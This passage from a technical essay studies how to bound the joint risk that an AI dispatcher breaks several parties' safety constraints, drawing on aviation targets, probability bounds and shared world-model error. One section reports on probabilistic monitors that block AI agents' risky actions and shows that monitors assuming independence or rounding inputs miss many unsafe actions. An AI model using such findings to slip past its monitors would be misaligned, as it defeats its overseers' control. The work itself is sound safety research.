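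The risk that the certificates permit but the policy doesn't use is easy to recover. Once the dispatcher's policy is final, the verifier should add up the p_i it has computed, not the ε_i the operator promised. Suppose three of the district's constraints each have a violation probability of 0.3% and the other seventeen are never violated. The certificates at 1% each still add up to 20%, but the computed risks add up to 0.9%, which meets the joint target without any assumption about dependence. The operator has to repeat the sum after every change of policy, because a retrained dispatcher may operate close to different limits.

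The rest of the gap comes from constraints that fail together, and the sum of the p_i cannot capture it.

### When one quantity drives every constraint

In one power-system model, the overlap is so complete that the number of constraints does not matter. *An Uncertainty Management Framework for Integrated Gas-Electric Energy Systems* (Roald, Sundar and colleagues, 2020) models a grid whose gas-fired generators compensate for forecast errors. Let Ω be the total surplus of power relative to the forecast, so that a negative Ω means a shortage. Generator i takes a fixed fraction β_i of the correction, changing its output by −β_iΩ, and has an upward reserve r_i⁺ and a downward reserve r_i⁻.

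Generator i runs out of upward reserve when the shortage exceeds its threshold, r_i⁺/β_i. All the generators face the same Ω, so a shortage large enough to exhaust any generator also exhausts the generator with the lowest threshold. The probability that at least one generator runs out of upward reserve is therefore the probability that that generator does, which its individual limit keeps at or below ε.

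The same reasoning applies to surpluses and downward reserves. A shortage and a surplus cannot happen at the same moment, so the two probabilities add:

P(some generator exceeds its reserve) ≤ ε + ε = 2ε.

This holds for any number of generators. For 100 generators, each with an upward and a downward limit, the union bound would give 200ε.

The result doesn't cover the power lines, because the flow on a line depends on where in the network the errors arise as well as on their total. It also applies to only one moment at a time. Over a day, Ω takes many values, so the dispatcher can run short at noon and have too much at night.

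Hou and Roald tested a simplified model of the same 24-node network, with uncertain power at only two nodes. Under normally distributed errors, individual limits of 1%, 5% and 10% led to joint violation rates of 3.4%, 15.8% and 29.5%. At 10%, the binding constraints were three line limits and a set of generator limits that all depended on one quantity. The generators could contribute at most 2 × 10% and the lines 3 × 10%, so the joint rate could not be much above 50%. The actual rate was lower because the violations overlapped further, since the same two sources of uncertainty caused all of them.

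Their study also estimates the cost of moving from individual limits to a joint one. They adjusted a common margin until the joint rate fell to 1%, which took 2.80 standard deviations. Dividing the 1% equally among all the constraints would have required more than 3.5 standard deviations, because the model has two limits for every node and two for every line. With the 2.80 margin, the generation cost was about 0.5% higher than with individual limits of 1%. This increase is small, but it comes from a small network with few binding limits and heavy overlap.

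For the district, a drought could serve as Ω. If each party's constraint failed only when the reservoir fell below that party's own threshold, the joint violation probability would equal that of the party with the highest threshold. Twenty certificates that each bound the violation probability at 1% would then give a joint bound of 1%. If some constraints also failed when the reservoir was too full, the joint bound would be 2%. The real district also has cables and transformers, whose faults don't depend on rain, so one shared quantity can't account for all the risk. Partial knowledge of dependence can still tighten the bound.

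### One in a billion flight hours

For about half a century, aviation has divided a joint target equally among individual risks without knowing how many risks there are. The FAA describes this history in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular that advises manufacturers of large aircraft on how to show that their systems are safe enough.

In the 1960s, while preparing to certify Concorde, the British aviation authority estimated that severe accidents occurred about once per million flight hours and that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. It therefore set a target of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all catastrophic failure conditions combined. A catastrophic failure condition is a state of the aircraft, such as an unrecoverable loss of control, that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft.

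The authority found it impractical to analyse every hazard and show that the total met the target. It assumed instead that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

This is the union bound with m = 100. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, starts from a different accident rate, about four per million hours in the 1970s, and reaches the same 10⁻⁷ by requiring an improvement. The accident statistics left some room for choice, but both accounts rely on the count of 100.

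If an aircraft has 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each can meet its limit exactly while the total reaches 3 × 10⁻⁷, three times the target. Analyzing each condition separately would not reveal the problem. If the aircraft has only 30, the manufacturer pays for more safety than the target requires. The count also depends on how engineers divide failures into conditions, and splitting one condition into two doubles the risk permitted for the same hardware.

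The limits are also approximate. The FAA accepts a calculated probability of up to 3 × 10⁻⁹ as "on the order of" the limit. If 300 conditions each had that probability, the total would be 9 × 10⁻⁷, close to the British authority's starting figure for the rate of severe accidents from all causes.

The circular doesn't treat 10⁻⁹ as a forecast of accident rates or as sufficient by itself. Apart from narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable. The FAA keeps the old figures because aircraft designed with them and these other rules have proved acceptably safe in service. That record is a good reason to keep the figures for airliners and a weaker one for new kinds of aircraft, but it doesn't confirm the count. Vincent reports that European regulators planned to apply the same 10⁻⁹ to electric air taxis carrying passengers over cities. Vincent also reports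 that no systematic process checks the assumptions of a safety assessment over an aircraft type's working life. When EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, consulted on rules for high-risk drones in 2024, several commenters objected that the limits per failure condition were arbitrary.

In aviation, engineers can add the risks of different failure conditions without assuming anything about how they are related. But a single condition often arises only when two components fail together, and engineers then multiply the two probabilities, which assumes that the failures are independent. One example in the circular combines a failure that has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ on a 2.5-hour flight with a hidden fault that has a probability of 4 × 10⁻³, which gives 10⁻⁹ for the pair. If one leaking pipe could cause both, the true probability might be as high as 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, or 250 times the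 calculated one. The circular therefore calls for separate studies of shared causes such as fires, leaks and maintenance errors. In the district, the hospital might lose its supply only if two cables fail on the same day. Running both cables in one trench would then raise the hospital's own risk, even though causes shared between parties keep the joint risk down.

The district's operator can count the constraints more easily than the aircraft designer can, because the parties have written them down. The operator should still decide whether to divide the risk by party or by constraint. If each constraint gets an equal share, a factory that splits its one voltage limit into three, one for each of three machines, gets three shares instead of one.

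The number of parties will also change. When a twenty-first party joins with a share of 0.05%, the shares add up to 1.05%, and the joint guarantee no longer follows. The operator could reopen the twenty existing certificates and cut every share to about 0.048%. It could instead set the shares at 0.04% from the start, which leaves room for 25 parties. Under the Gaussian assumption, the five spare places increase each party's margin from 3.29 to 3.35 standard deviations. If only the mean and variance are known, the margin increases from 44.7 to 50. Either way, the joint certificate should state how many constraints it covers, so that every party can tell when it is out of date.

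## Tightening the joint bound with what is known about dependence

If each of the district's twenty parties has a violation probability of 0.5%, the joint risk is at most 10% by the union bound. An operator who can prove that some of the constraints fail together can certify a lower joint risk, and the easiest evidence to obtain is about pairs of constraints.

### Overlaps between pairs

The overlap of parties i and j is p_ij = P(V_i ∩ V_j), the probability that a run breaks both constraints. Draw each party as a point, and add lines between points until exactly one route connects any two of them. The result is a spanning tree, which for twenty points always has 19 lines. The Hunter–Worsley bound adds up the individual probabilities and subtracts the overlaps along the tree T:

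p ≤ (p_1 + … + p_m) − (sum of p_ij over the lines of T).

This is safe because every day with at least one failure is still counted at least once. If k constraints fail on a day, the sum of the individual probabilities counts that day k times. A tree has no loops, so at most k − 1 of its lines can connect two of the k parties whose constraints failed, and the subtraction removes the day at most k − 1 times.

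Suppose that a fault on the main power line breaks all twenty constraints, that it happens on 0.25% of days, and that it accounts for half of each party's 0.5%. Each overlap is then at least 0.25%, and the bound falls by almost half:

20 × 0.5% − 19 × 0.25% = 10% − 4.75% = 5.25%.

The main line fails on 25 of 10,000 days, and each of the 20 parties has 25 other bad days. If those other days are all different, the total is 25 + 20 × 25 = 525, so these facts alone cannot justify an upper bound below 5.25%. Subtracting all 190 pairwise overlaps instead of 19 would give an impossible bound of −37.5%.

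Any spanning tree gives a valid bound, and the one with the largest total overlap gives the tightest. Kruskal's algorithm finds it by going through the pairs from the largest overlap to the smallest and keeping each pair that doesn't close a loop. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) applies the bound to the moments of a robot's journey, and also tests a simple chain that links each moment to the next. The same chain would tighten the bound for the factory, whose 1% risk per hour became 24% per day under the union bound. If breaches last long enough that any two successive hours have a 0.8% chance of both containing one, the daily bound is 24% − 23 × 0.8% = 5.6%.

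The verifier needs only lower bounds on the overlaps. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, cite a proof that no method can improve on Hunter–Worsley when only lower bounds are available. To keep the bound valid, engineers have to round each p_i up and each p_ij down. Someone who rounds up the main line's fault rate "to be safe" subtracts too much and may certify a false bound.

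If the exact overlap between every pair of events is known, a tighter bound than Hunter–Worsley may exist. In an example by Ramachandra and Natarajan, four events have probabilities of 0.35, 0.19, 0.13 and 0.20. Hunter–Worsley gives 0.80 for their union, while the highest value consistent with all six overlaps is 0.784. *Probability bounds with cherry trees* (2001) improves on Hunter–Worsley by also using the probabilities that three events happen together. *Tree Bounds for Sums of Bernoulli Random Variables* (2019) uses overlaps along a tree to bound the probability of k or more events, which suits an operator who promised a limit on many simultaneous failures.

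Evidence that pairs are independent tightens the bound much less. If each of twenty parties has a 1% risk and every pair is independent, the best possible bound is 19.81%, against 20% from the union bound. Full independence would give 18.2%, but independence between pairs does not guarantee it. Ramachandra and Natarajan proved that some joint distribution always reaches the pairwise bound, and that the union bound never exceeds it by more than a third.

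### Positive dependence

Sometimes nobody can put numbers on the overlaps, but there is reason to think that whatever harms one party harms the others. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, made this idea precise. They called random variables T_1, …, T_n associated if

Cov[F(T), G(T)] ≥ 0

for every pair of functions F and G that never decrease when one of the variables increases. A non-negative covariance means that F and G do not tend to move in opposite directions.

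They proved that independent variables are associated, and that non-decreasing functions of associated variables are associated too. When the functions record whether each constraint fails, it follows that

P(all constraints hold) ≥ (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_m).

The joint risk is then no higher than it would be under independence. To use this result, the operator has to establish that the underlying causes of trouble in the district are independent and that a worse value of any cause never turns a breach into a success for any party. Heat and electricity demand are not independent, but the modeller can describe demand as an increasing function of heat plus an independent remainder. Esary and colleagues also covered equipment that repeatedly fails and gets repaired, if the times to failure and repair follow exponential distributions. The result can therefore apply to a whole day as well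 as a single moment.

An AI dispatcher can easily violate the second condition. It might slow the waterworks' pumps in a mild shortage, but in a severe one cut off the factory and run the pumps at full speed, so the waterworks would do better in the worse shortage. Rain is a problem for a different reason, because too little of it breaks the river authority's constraint and too much might break another party's.

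Normally distributed errors allow another argument. The Gaussian correlation inequality, whose proof by Thomas Royen Latała and Matlak (2015) wrote out in *Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality*, concerns jointly normal errors X_i with mean zero and symmetric limits |X_i| ≤ t_i. For any division of the limits into two groups,

P(all limits hold) ≥ P(first group holds) × P(second group holds),

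whatever the correlations, including negative ones. Khatri and Šidák had already proved the case in which one group is a single limit. Applying their result repeatedly is enough to get the product of twenty separate probabilities. Royen's version also lets the operator multiply a joint guarantee for the emergency services by a joint guarantee for everyone else.

The factory's constraint has the right form because its voltage can be at most 5% above or below nominal, but the river authority's does not, since it sets only a minimum. With one-sided limits, the joint risk can be the full sum of the individual risks. This happens if one party needs X to stay below 2 and another needs it to stay above −2, because their constraints never fail together. *The Gaussian correlation inequality for centered convex sets* (2025) extends the theorem to some asymmetric regions, but the average of the error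 within each region must still be zero, which excludes a constraint that sets only a minimum.

Even where these theorems apply, they tighten the bound only slightly when risk is low. For twenty parties, each with a risk of 0.5%, positive dependence lowers the bound from 10% to 9.5%, while the main-line overlaps lowered it to 5.25%. The theorems guarantee only as much overlap as independence would produce, which is very little when breaches are rare.

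An example system from Esary and colleagues shows the same thing. It has three components and works as long as at least two of them do, so it fails if both components in any of the three pairs are down. If each component is independently down 10% of the time, the system fails 2.8% of the time. Association gives an upper bound of 2.97%, and the union bound over the three pairs gives 3%.

### The worst case that fits the facts

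An operator may have several kinds of information, such as a few overlaps and a rule that two particular constraints cannot fail together. The exact bound is then the highest joint risk consistent with all of it.

A linear program can find it. List every possible pattern of failures. For two parties there are four: neither fails, only the first fails, only the second fails, or both fail. Give each pattern an unknown probability, and maximise the total probability of the patterns with at least one failure, subject to these conditions:

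- The probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1.
- For each party i, the patterns in which its constraint fails add up to p_i.
- For each known overlap, the patterns in which both constraints fail add up to p_ij.
- Patterns that are known to be impossible have probability 0.

Each additional party doubles the number of patterns, so m parties require 2^m unknowns. Twenty parties require 1,048,576, which is large but manageable for a computation done in advance, and forty require about a trillion. If only the individual probabilities are known, the program returns the union bound, capped at 100%, so it is useful only to someone who has additional facts.

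This problem is closely related to probabilistic satisfiability, the computer science problem of deciding whether any joint distribution can produce a given set of probabilities for logical statements. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who believes that every patient with a disease has at least two of three genes. Studies find each gene in 60% of the patients, so patients have an average of 1.8 of the genes, which contradicts the doctor's belief. Certificates from different verifiers could contradict each other in the same way, and the linear program would then have no solution.

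Probabilistic satisfiability is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. It is at least as hard as ordinary logical satisfiability, because setting every probability to 1 turns it into that problem. It is in the class NP because, if a solution exists for k facts, there is one that needs at most k + 1 patterns, and a computer can check such a short list quickly. Ramachandra and Natarajan note that the problem is NP-complete even when the facts are only individual probabilities and pairwise overlaps.

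Large cases can still sometimes be solved. Finger describes column generation, which starts with a few patterns and adds others only when they could improve the solution. According to *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2025), the program needs only on the order of n·d^w unknowns for n variables with d possible values each, where w is small if the facts link variables in small groups arranged like a tree. For twenty yes-or-no variables and w = 5, that is about 640 unknowns instead of about a million. The question "did anything fail?" involves all twenty parties, so the modeller would first have to break it into steps that each involve only a few variables.

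### A fast bound for AI agents

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents that run commands and send files. A monitor checks each action before it happens and blocks it if the probability of breaking a security rule could exceed a threshold. The monitor's inputs are uncertain because they come from classifiers that estimate whether a text is confidential and from redaction tools that sometimes miss text they should remove.

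In one example, an agent is about to call an outside service with two user messages about unreleased revenue figures. A classifier gives a probability of 0.45 that the first message contains protected information and 0.25 that the second does. The rule forbids the call if either does, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Relation between the two messages | Probability that at least one is protected | Decision |
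|---|---|---|
| Full overlap | 0.45 | Allow |
| Independent | 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.5875 | Block |
| Never both (worst case) | 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 | Block |

A monitor that first rounds each message to "protected" or "harmless" at 0.5 would label both messages harmless and allow the call. A monitor that assumes independence happens to make the right decision here, but with a threshold of 0.6 it would allow a call whose worst-case risk is 0.70.

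The exact linear program is too slow to run before every action, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues replaced it with a semidefinite program. This program drops the patterns and keeps only a table of second moments, which for yes-or-no variables are the individual probabilities and the pairwise overlaps. Logical steps become simple equations between table entries, such as p_x + p_y − p_xy for the probability of "x or y". The table must also be positive semidefinite, meaning that no weighted sum of the variables can have a negative average square.

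Every joint distribution yields a table that meets these conditions, so the maximum is never too low and the bound is valid. The maximum can be too high, because some tables that meet the conditions don't correspond to any distribution. For the district's twenty constraints and the 19 steps that combine them with "or", the table would have 820 distinct entries, compared with about a million patterns. Anyone who rebuilds the program should also require non-negative overlaps, a condition missing from the printed version. Without it, the bound for the two messages is still valid but looser, at 0.80 instead of 0.70.

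They tested the method on three benchmarks. Intercode-NL2Bash supplied 197 sequences of shell commands, to which they added a final step that shares a file. ATBench supplied 377 records of agents using tools. The third benchmark consisted of six tasks about secrets leaking through a processor's registers and memory. For the two agent benchmarks, they generated the input probabilities at random and kept only cases small enough for the exact program to solve, with at most 12 input facts and rules in total.

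The comparison methods were Praline, an earlier solver that also allows for correlation, a simulation that assumes independence, and a monitor that rounds each input to yes or no. An action counted as unsafe if its true worst-case probability exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the methods blocked these shares of the unsafe actions:

| Method | Intercode | ATBench | Processor leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
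| Semidefinite program | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Praline | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Simulation assuming independence | 70.2% | 91.9% | 81.0% |
| Rounding each input | 70.2% | 95.0% | 14.3% |

The semidefinite program also blocked every unsafe action at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8. It blocked safe actions in only one setting, ATBench at 0.8, where 1.7% of its blocks were unnecessary. This suggests that the bound is tight, but Solko-Breslin and colleagues measured tightness only through these decisions and did not report the numerical gap between their bound and the exact one. That gap can be large without changing a decision if both values are on the same side of the threshold.

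The program took an average of 221 milliseconds on Intercode and 303 on ATBench, while Praline took 1,015 and 7,227. On the processor tasks, where the program also had to handle known correlations, it was slower than Praline, taking 1,927 milliseconds to Praline's 330.

The benchmark defines safety by the worst case, so an action missed under the independence assumption had too high a worst-case risk but did not necessarily leak anything. Much of the simulation's shortfall in blocking unsafe actions came from drawing each input probability at random from its permitted range, while the worst case generally uses the top of the range. When Solko-Breslin and colleagues gave the simulation the top values in a later test on Intercode, the share of unsafe actions it blocked rose from 60.0% to 95.8% at the 0.2 threshold, and from 70.2% to 83.0% at 0.5.

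Assuming independence can also make a monitor too strict. In another version of the test, all the input files were positively correlated and the redaction failures were independent. At the 0.2 threshold, only 60.6% of the simulation's blocks were justified, compared with 98.2% for the semidefinite program, which could use the known correlations.

When an agent merges many uncertain inputs over many steps and nobody knows how they are related, the method's worst-case bound can climb to 100% even if each input's risk is tiny. The exact worst case climbs too, so lowering the bound requires more facts about dependence rather than better computation.

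### Which bound to use inside an optimisation

Once a policy is finished, a verifier can compute the overlaps and subtract them. During the search for a policy, the overlaps change with every candidate, so a tighter formula may not be worth the extra computation.

*Approximating Two-Stage Chance-Constrained Programs with Classical Probability Bounds* (Singh and Watson, 2019) compares several formulas in a scheduling problem with 24 hourly constraints and a joint risk of 1% or 3%. The conservative formulas are the union bound and a tighter bound that subtracts 2/m times the sum of all pairwise overlaps from it. This tighter bound is the average of the Hunter–Worsley bound over all spanning trees, so the best tree always does at least as well. In theory, the tighter bound is never worse than the union bound.

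In practice, the union bound nearly always produced the best safe schedule. The solver finished within three seconds with the union bound, but with the stricter formula it hit its 35-minute limit in 15 of 16 cases. In the remaining case it found the true optimum, which was about 3% better than the union bound's schedule. Singh and Watson estimated how much better an ideal schedule could be by using formulas that understate the joint risk. A linearised inequality by Dawson and Sankoff nearly always gave the closest estimate.

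In the cases with a known optimum, schedules found with the union bound were worth 2.0% to 3.7% less than the best possible at a joint risk of 1%, and 7.3% to 8.5% less at 3%. High correlation between the hours usually made the problems harder to solve. The study did not include Hunter–Worsley, and its solver is several years old, so results affected by the time limits might be different now. Still, the district could sensibly search with the union bound and then recompute the chosen policy's joint risk, accounting for the overlaps. If the new figure is well below 1%, the operator can relax some individual limits and search again.

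### What would justify a claim about dependence

Assuming independence without justification can understate the risk, and by how much depends on what the verifier is calculating. The true probability that at least one constraint fails is at most e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58 times the probability calculated under independence, a limit that Ramachandra and Natarajan discuss. In the lottery that cuts off exactly one party each day, the ratio approaches this limit as the number of parties grows.

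There is no such limit for the probability that several safeguards all fail. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe an agent that runs the same redaction tool twice on one file. If the tool misses a name on the first pass, it will miss it again on the second, so if the probability of a miss is p, the probability that both passes miss the name is also p. Assuming independence would give p², which is a hundred times too low when p = 1%.

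Operating records can rarely show whether two constraints fail independently. Two independent constraints that each fail on 0.5% of days would fail together about once in 40,000 days, or 110 years, so ten years without a joint failure would provide almost no evidence about whether they are independent. Frequent overlaps are easier to confirm, since constraints that fail together on 0.25% of days should do so about nine times in ten years. Simulation can supply many more days, but an overlap estimated from them is uncertain, so the verifier should subtract a lower confidence limit on the overlap and include that limit's chance of error in β.

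Most of the evidence has to come from how the system works:

| Claim | What the operator should show |
|---|---|
| Two constraints fail together at least this often | A shared cause that breaks both, with a proven minimum frequency |
| Breaches coincide at least as often as by chance | Independent underlying causes, each of which harms every party in the same direction under the current policy |
| Two constraints fail independently | Separate equipment, supplies and maintenance, no common exposure to weather, and no decision by the dispatcher that trades one party's supply for the other's |

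The last claim is the hardest to support in the district, because dividing scarce water and power among the parties is the dispatcher's job. A proof of independence inside the world model would also not account for false assumptions in the model that could cause several constraints to fail at once.

These claims also depend on the policy. Suppose the operator retrains the dispatcher and it learns to protect half the parties when the main line fails. Fewer constraints then fail together, so the old overlaps of 0.25% no longer hold. If the dispatcher uses the risk this frees to save money on other days, each party's risk can still be 0.5% while the joint risk rises above the certified 5.25%.

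## Allowing for errors in the world model that all parties share

Every bound so far assumes that one world model, W, is correct. If the river gauge behind W reads 10% too high, that single error could invalidate all twenty guarantees, including those of the river authority, the hospital, the waterworks and everyone else who depends on the reservoir. A joint bound for the real district must therefore include δ, the probability that W is wrong, and the size of the bound depends on how many times δ is counted.

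### Counting the shared error once

Call W wrong if at least one party's certified bound is false in the real district. An error that only makes W too pessimistic doesn't count. Now split the probability of any breach into two cases:

P(any breach) = δ · P(any breach | W wrong) + (1 − δ) · P(any breach | W right).

If W is wrong, the certificates tell us nothing, so the safe value for the first conditional probability is 1. If W is right, the union bound applies. This gives

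P(any breach) ≤ δ + ε_1 + … + ε_m,

where each ε_i is the bound computed on the assumption that W is right.

Take δ = 0.5%, ε_i = 0.05% and twenty parties. Each party's own risk, with the model error included, is at most 0.5% + 0.05% = 0.55%. An auditor who adds up twenty of these figures gets 11%. That is a valid bound but a wasteful one, because it counts the same model error twenty times. Counting it once gives

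0.5% + 20 × 0.05% = 1.5%.

This still misses the district's 1% target. To meet it, the twenty parties would have to share the remaining 0.5%, or 0.025% each. If δ were 1%, nothing would remain to share. With δ = 2%, as in the sample certificate near the beginning, no division of risk can meet a 1% target, because the bound is 2% even if every ε_i is zero.

The operator then has to improve W or add protection that works whether or not W is right. For example, a mechanical float valve that keeps the river's flow above 3 cubic metres per second doesn't depend on the dispatcher's software. If such devices limit the chance of any breach to q when W is wrong, the first term falls from δ to δq.

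W also contains many assumptions, and few parties rely on all of them. Let δ_k be the probability that assumption k is false. The joint bound is then the sum of all the δ_k plus the sum of all the ε_i, while party i's own bound includes only the assumptions behind its certificate. Suppose the 0.5% consists of three parts:

| Assumption | Chance that it is false | Parties relying on it |
|---|---|---|
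| The river gauge is accurate | 0.2% | 12 |
| The demand records are representative | 0.2% | 20 |
| The factory's wiring diagram is correct | 0.1% | 1 |

Added party by party, these come to 2.4% + 4% + 0.1% = 6.5%. Added assumption by assumption, they come to 0.5%.

The resulting 1.5% includes δ = 0.5%, the probability the auditors assign to the model being wrong. A wrong model is wrong every day, so the 1.5% is not a forecast of 15 bad days in 1,000. The auditors are 99.5% confident that at most about ten days in 1,000 will be bad, and they guarantee nothing if the model is wrong. For the same reason, δ is also added only once when the bound covers several days. The bound for thirty days is 0.5% + 30 × 1% = 30.5%, whereas adding thirty daily bounds of 1.5% would give 45%.

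### One model or twenty

Would the parties be safer if each had a model of its own? Suppose every model has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, a wrong model breaks every constraint that relies on it, and the twenty separate models go wrong independently. Ignoring the ordinary risks ε_i:

| | One shared model | Twenty separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Each party's risk | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Expected number of violations | 0.1 | 0.1 |
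| At least one constraint fails | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| More than three fail | 0.5% | 0.0003% |
| All twenty fail | 0.5% | practically zero |

With the shared model, the chance that anyone is harmed is about nineteen times lower, but the chance of needing more than the district's three mobile generators and three water tankers is well over a thousand times higher. An operator with a joint target should therefore prefer the shared model, while one who has promised to limit simultaneous failures should worry about it.

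The right-hand column makes separate models look better than they are, because the errors of twenty teams working from the same gauge and the same textbooks would not be independent. Twenty parties can also pool their money to audit a single model, which might lower δ itself.

### The worst case over a set of models

Modellers who can't agree on one world model W can list several and require the guarantee to hold under each. Then δ is the probability that none of the listed models is right.

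Suppose two models describe a dry summer. In model A, heat raises evening demand for power, which mainly threatens the hospital. In model B, the springs that feed the reservoir fail, which mainly threatens the river authority.

| | Hospital | River authority | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Model B | 0.1% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Worst model for each party | 1% | 1% | 2% |

A verifier that prepares each certificate separately will report 1% to both parties, and the two certificates add up to 2%. Yet neither model gives both parties a risk of 1%. The joint bound has to cover only the worst total under any one model, which is 1.1%. Writing p_i(w) for party i's risk under model w, the general rule is

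max over w of [p_1(w) + … + p_m(w)] ≤ [max over w of p_1(w)] + … + [max over w of p_m(w)].

The gap can grow with the number of parties. Suppose there are twenty parties and twenty models, and each model gives a different party a risk of 1% and the others 0.1% each. The separate worst cases add up to 20%, but the total under each model is only 2.9%. There is no gap if one model is the worst for everyone, as when the models differ only in how much water the reservoir holds. Certificates should therefore list a party's risk under every model, not just the highest figure, so that anyone can add the risks model by model.

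The 1.1% figure also depends on one model describing the whole day. If the hospital is at risk at noon and the river at night, and the world can switch from model A to model B in the evening, the joint risk can reach 2%. The certificate should state whether the world may switch between models during a run.

Each added model lowers δ, the chance that no model is right, but may raise the worst-case risk. With models A and B, the worst case is 1.1%, so if the auditors put δ at 0.5%, the total is 1.6%. Adding a third model, in which a release gate can jam, might raise the worst case to 1.3% and lower δ to 0.2%, which reduces the total only slightly, to 1.5%. A fourth, outlandish model might barely lower δ but raise the worst case so much that no policy passes.

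A learning system can build the set of models from data. Delgrange describes a method called safe policy improvement, which keeps every model consistent with the observations and accepts a new policy only if it is certifiably no worse than the old one under all of them. The method needs a lot of data and doesn't yet scale to large, general environments.

### A probability for each model

If the modeller can give each model a probability, they can use those probabilities as weights to average the models' violation probabilities, but the average can be badly wrong if the true model has a low weight. For example, if only the true model predicts harm, the average will understate the risk. If one of the models is correct, even if we don't know which, using the highest violation probability from any model is always safe, but that probability may come from a model that hardly fits the data. *Can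 a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the highest violation probability among the models that are still credible.

Each theory starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior probability as data arrive. The theories must form a finite or infinite list that includes the true theory with a prior above zero. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the true theory's posterior tends to 1. After enough data, the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted probability of harm always predicts a probability of harm at least as high as the true one. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. Observations also aren't independent draws when a dispatcher changes the state of the reservoir with every decision.

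A second result drops the assumption of independent draws. Let γ be the chance that the bound fails (the paper uses δ for this). The argument runs as follows:

1. Data generated by the true theory don't count against it on average. More exactly, the reciprocal of its posterior never rises in expectation.
2. The chance that this reciprocal ever grows by a factor of 1/γ is therefore at most γ. So with probability at least 1 − γ, the true theory's posterior never falls below γ times its prior.
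3. Rank the theories by posterior, and keep each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. This combined posterior is at most 1, so if α is below γ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in the kept set.
4. The highest probability of harm that any kept theory predicts is then at least the true probability.

Bengio and colleagues consider a single kind of harm, but their argument also works well for many parties. The bounds for every party and time fail only if the true theory leaves the kept set, so γ is counted only once, as δ was. If harm means a breach of any constraint by midnight, the verifier can use the highest joint probability under any single theory in the set instead of adding up separate worst cases.

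The drawback of this approach is its caution. With 1,000 equally likely theories and γ = 1%, α must be below 0.00001, so a theory with a posterior probability of one in 100,000 can still block an action. Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated machine with ten levers. Each lever paid a random reward, and the machine exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold. The agent had to infer which of 1,024 possible reward rules applied, and a guardrail blocked levers whose estimated risk of explosion was too high.

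With α near 0, the guardrail refused almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. The agent died often when α was near 1, because the guardrail blocked hardly anything. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as simple averaging. But with 1,024 equally likely rules, the theorem gives a guarantee only if α is below about 0.001. When α was large, the risk of levers with a true risk of 50% was usually underestimated, even though the estimates were high enough for most levers overall.

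The experiment also shows that a limit on the risk of each action can leave the total risk high. Even with a guardrail that used the true rule, the agent often died when each action was allowed a 10% risk, because 25 such actions carry a 93% risk in total. Under the same limit, the total could be even higher for the district, which makes 288 decisions a day.

Bengio and colleagues list further obstacles, including the amount of computation needed to find posteriors for realistic theories and the chance that an agent learns to exploit errors in a learned risk estimate. For the district, the assumption about the prior matters most. If no theory on the list includes the missing pipe, the true theory has a prior of zero and the bound guarantees nothing about the real district. The Bayesian method reduces the harm from being unsure which listed theory is right, but the chance that all of them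 are wrong is still δ.

### Would a second, independent model help?

If one model is wrong with probability 0.5%, the operator could hire another team to build a second and accept only policies that pass under both. The guarantee then fails only if both models are wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to redundant parts, noting that if two components each fail at most once in n uses, and they fail independently, both fail together at most once in n² uses. Their examples include several sensors on one car and an ensemble of AI models that screens for malicious inputs. Using two world models would bring δ down from 0.5% to 0.0025%, but this calculation requires their errors to be independent.

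Knight and Leveson tested that assumption on software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment, where all 27 ran on the same million inputs.

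Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false at limited numerical precision. Others forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed the first mistake to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the second to a poor understanding of geometry, rather than to the specification.

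In their figures, at least one program failed on 1.65% of inputs, compared with the 1.88% expected if the programs failed independently. Shared failures therefore lowered the chance of any failure by about an eighth, but made simultaneous failure ten times as likely.

Proponents of the method attacked the study, and the two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had been careful not to overstate the result. The study covered one small program, and it showed that voting may help less than the theory predicts, not that voting never helps.

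Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake of computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Changing the language did little to prevent this. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

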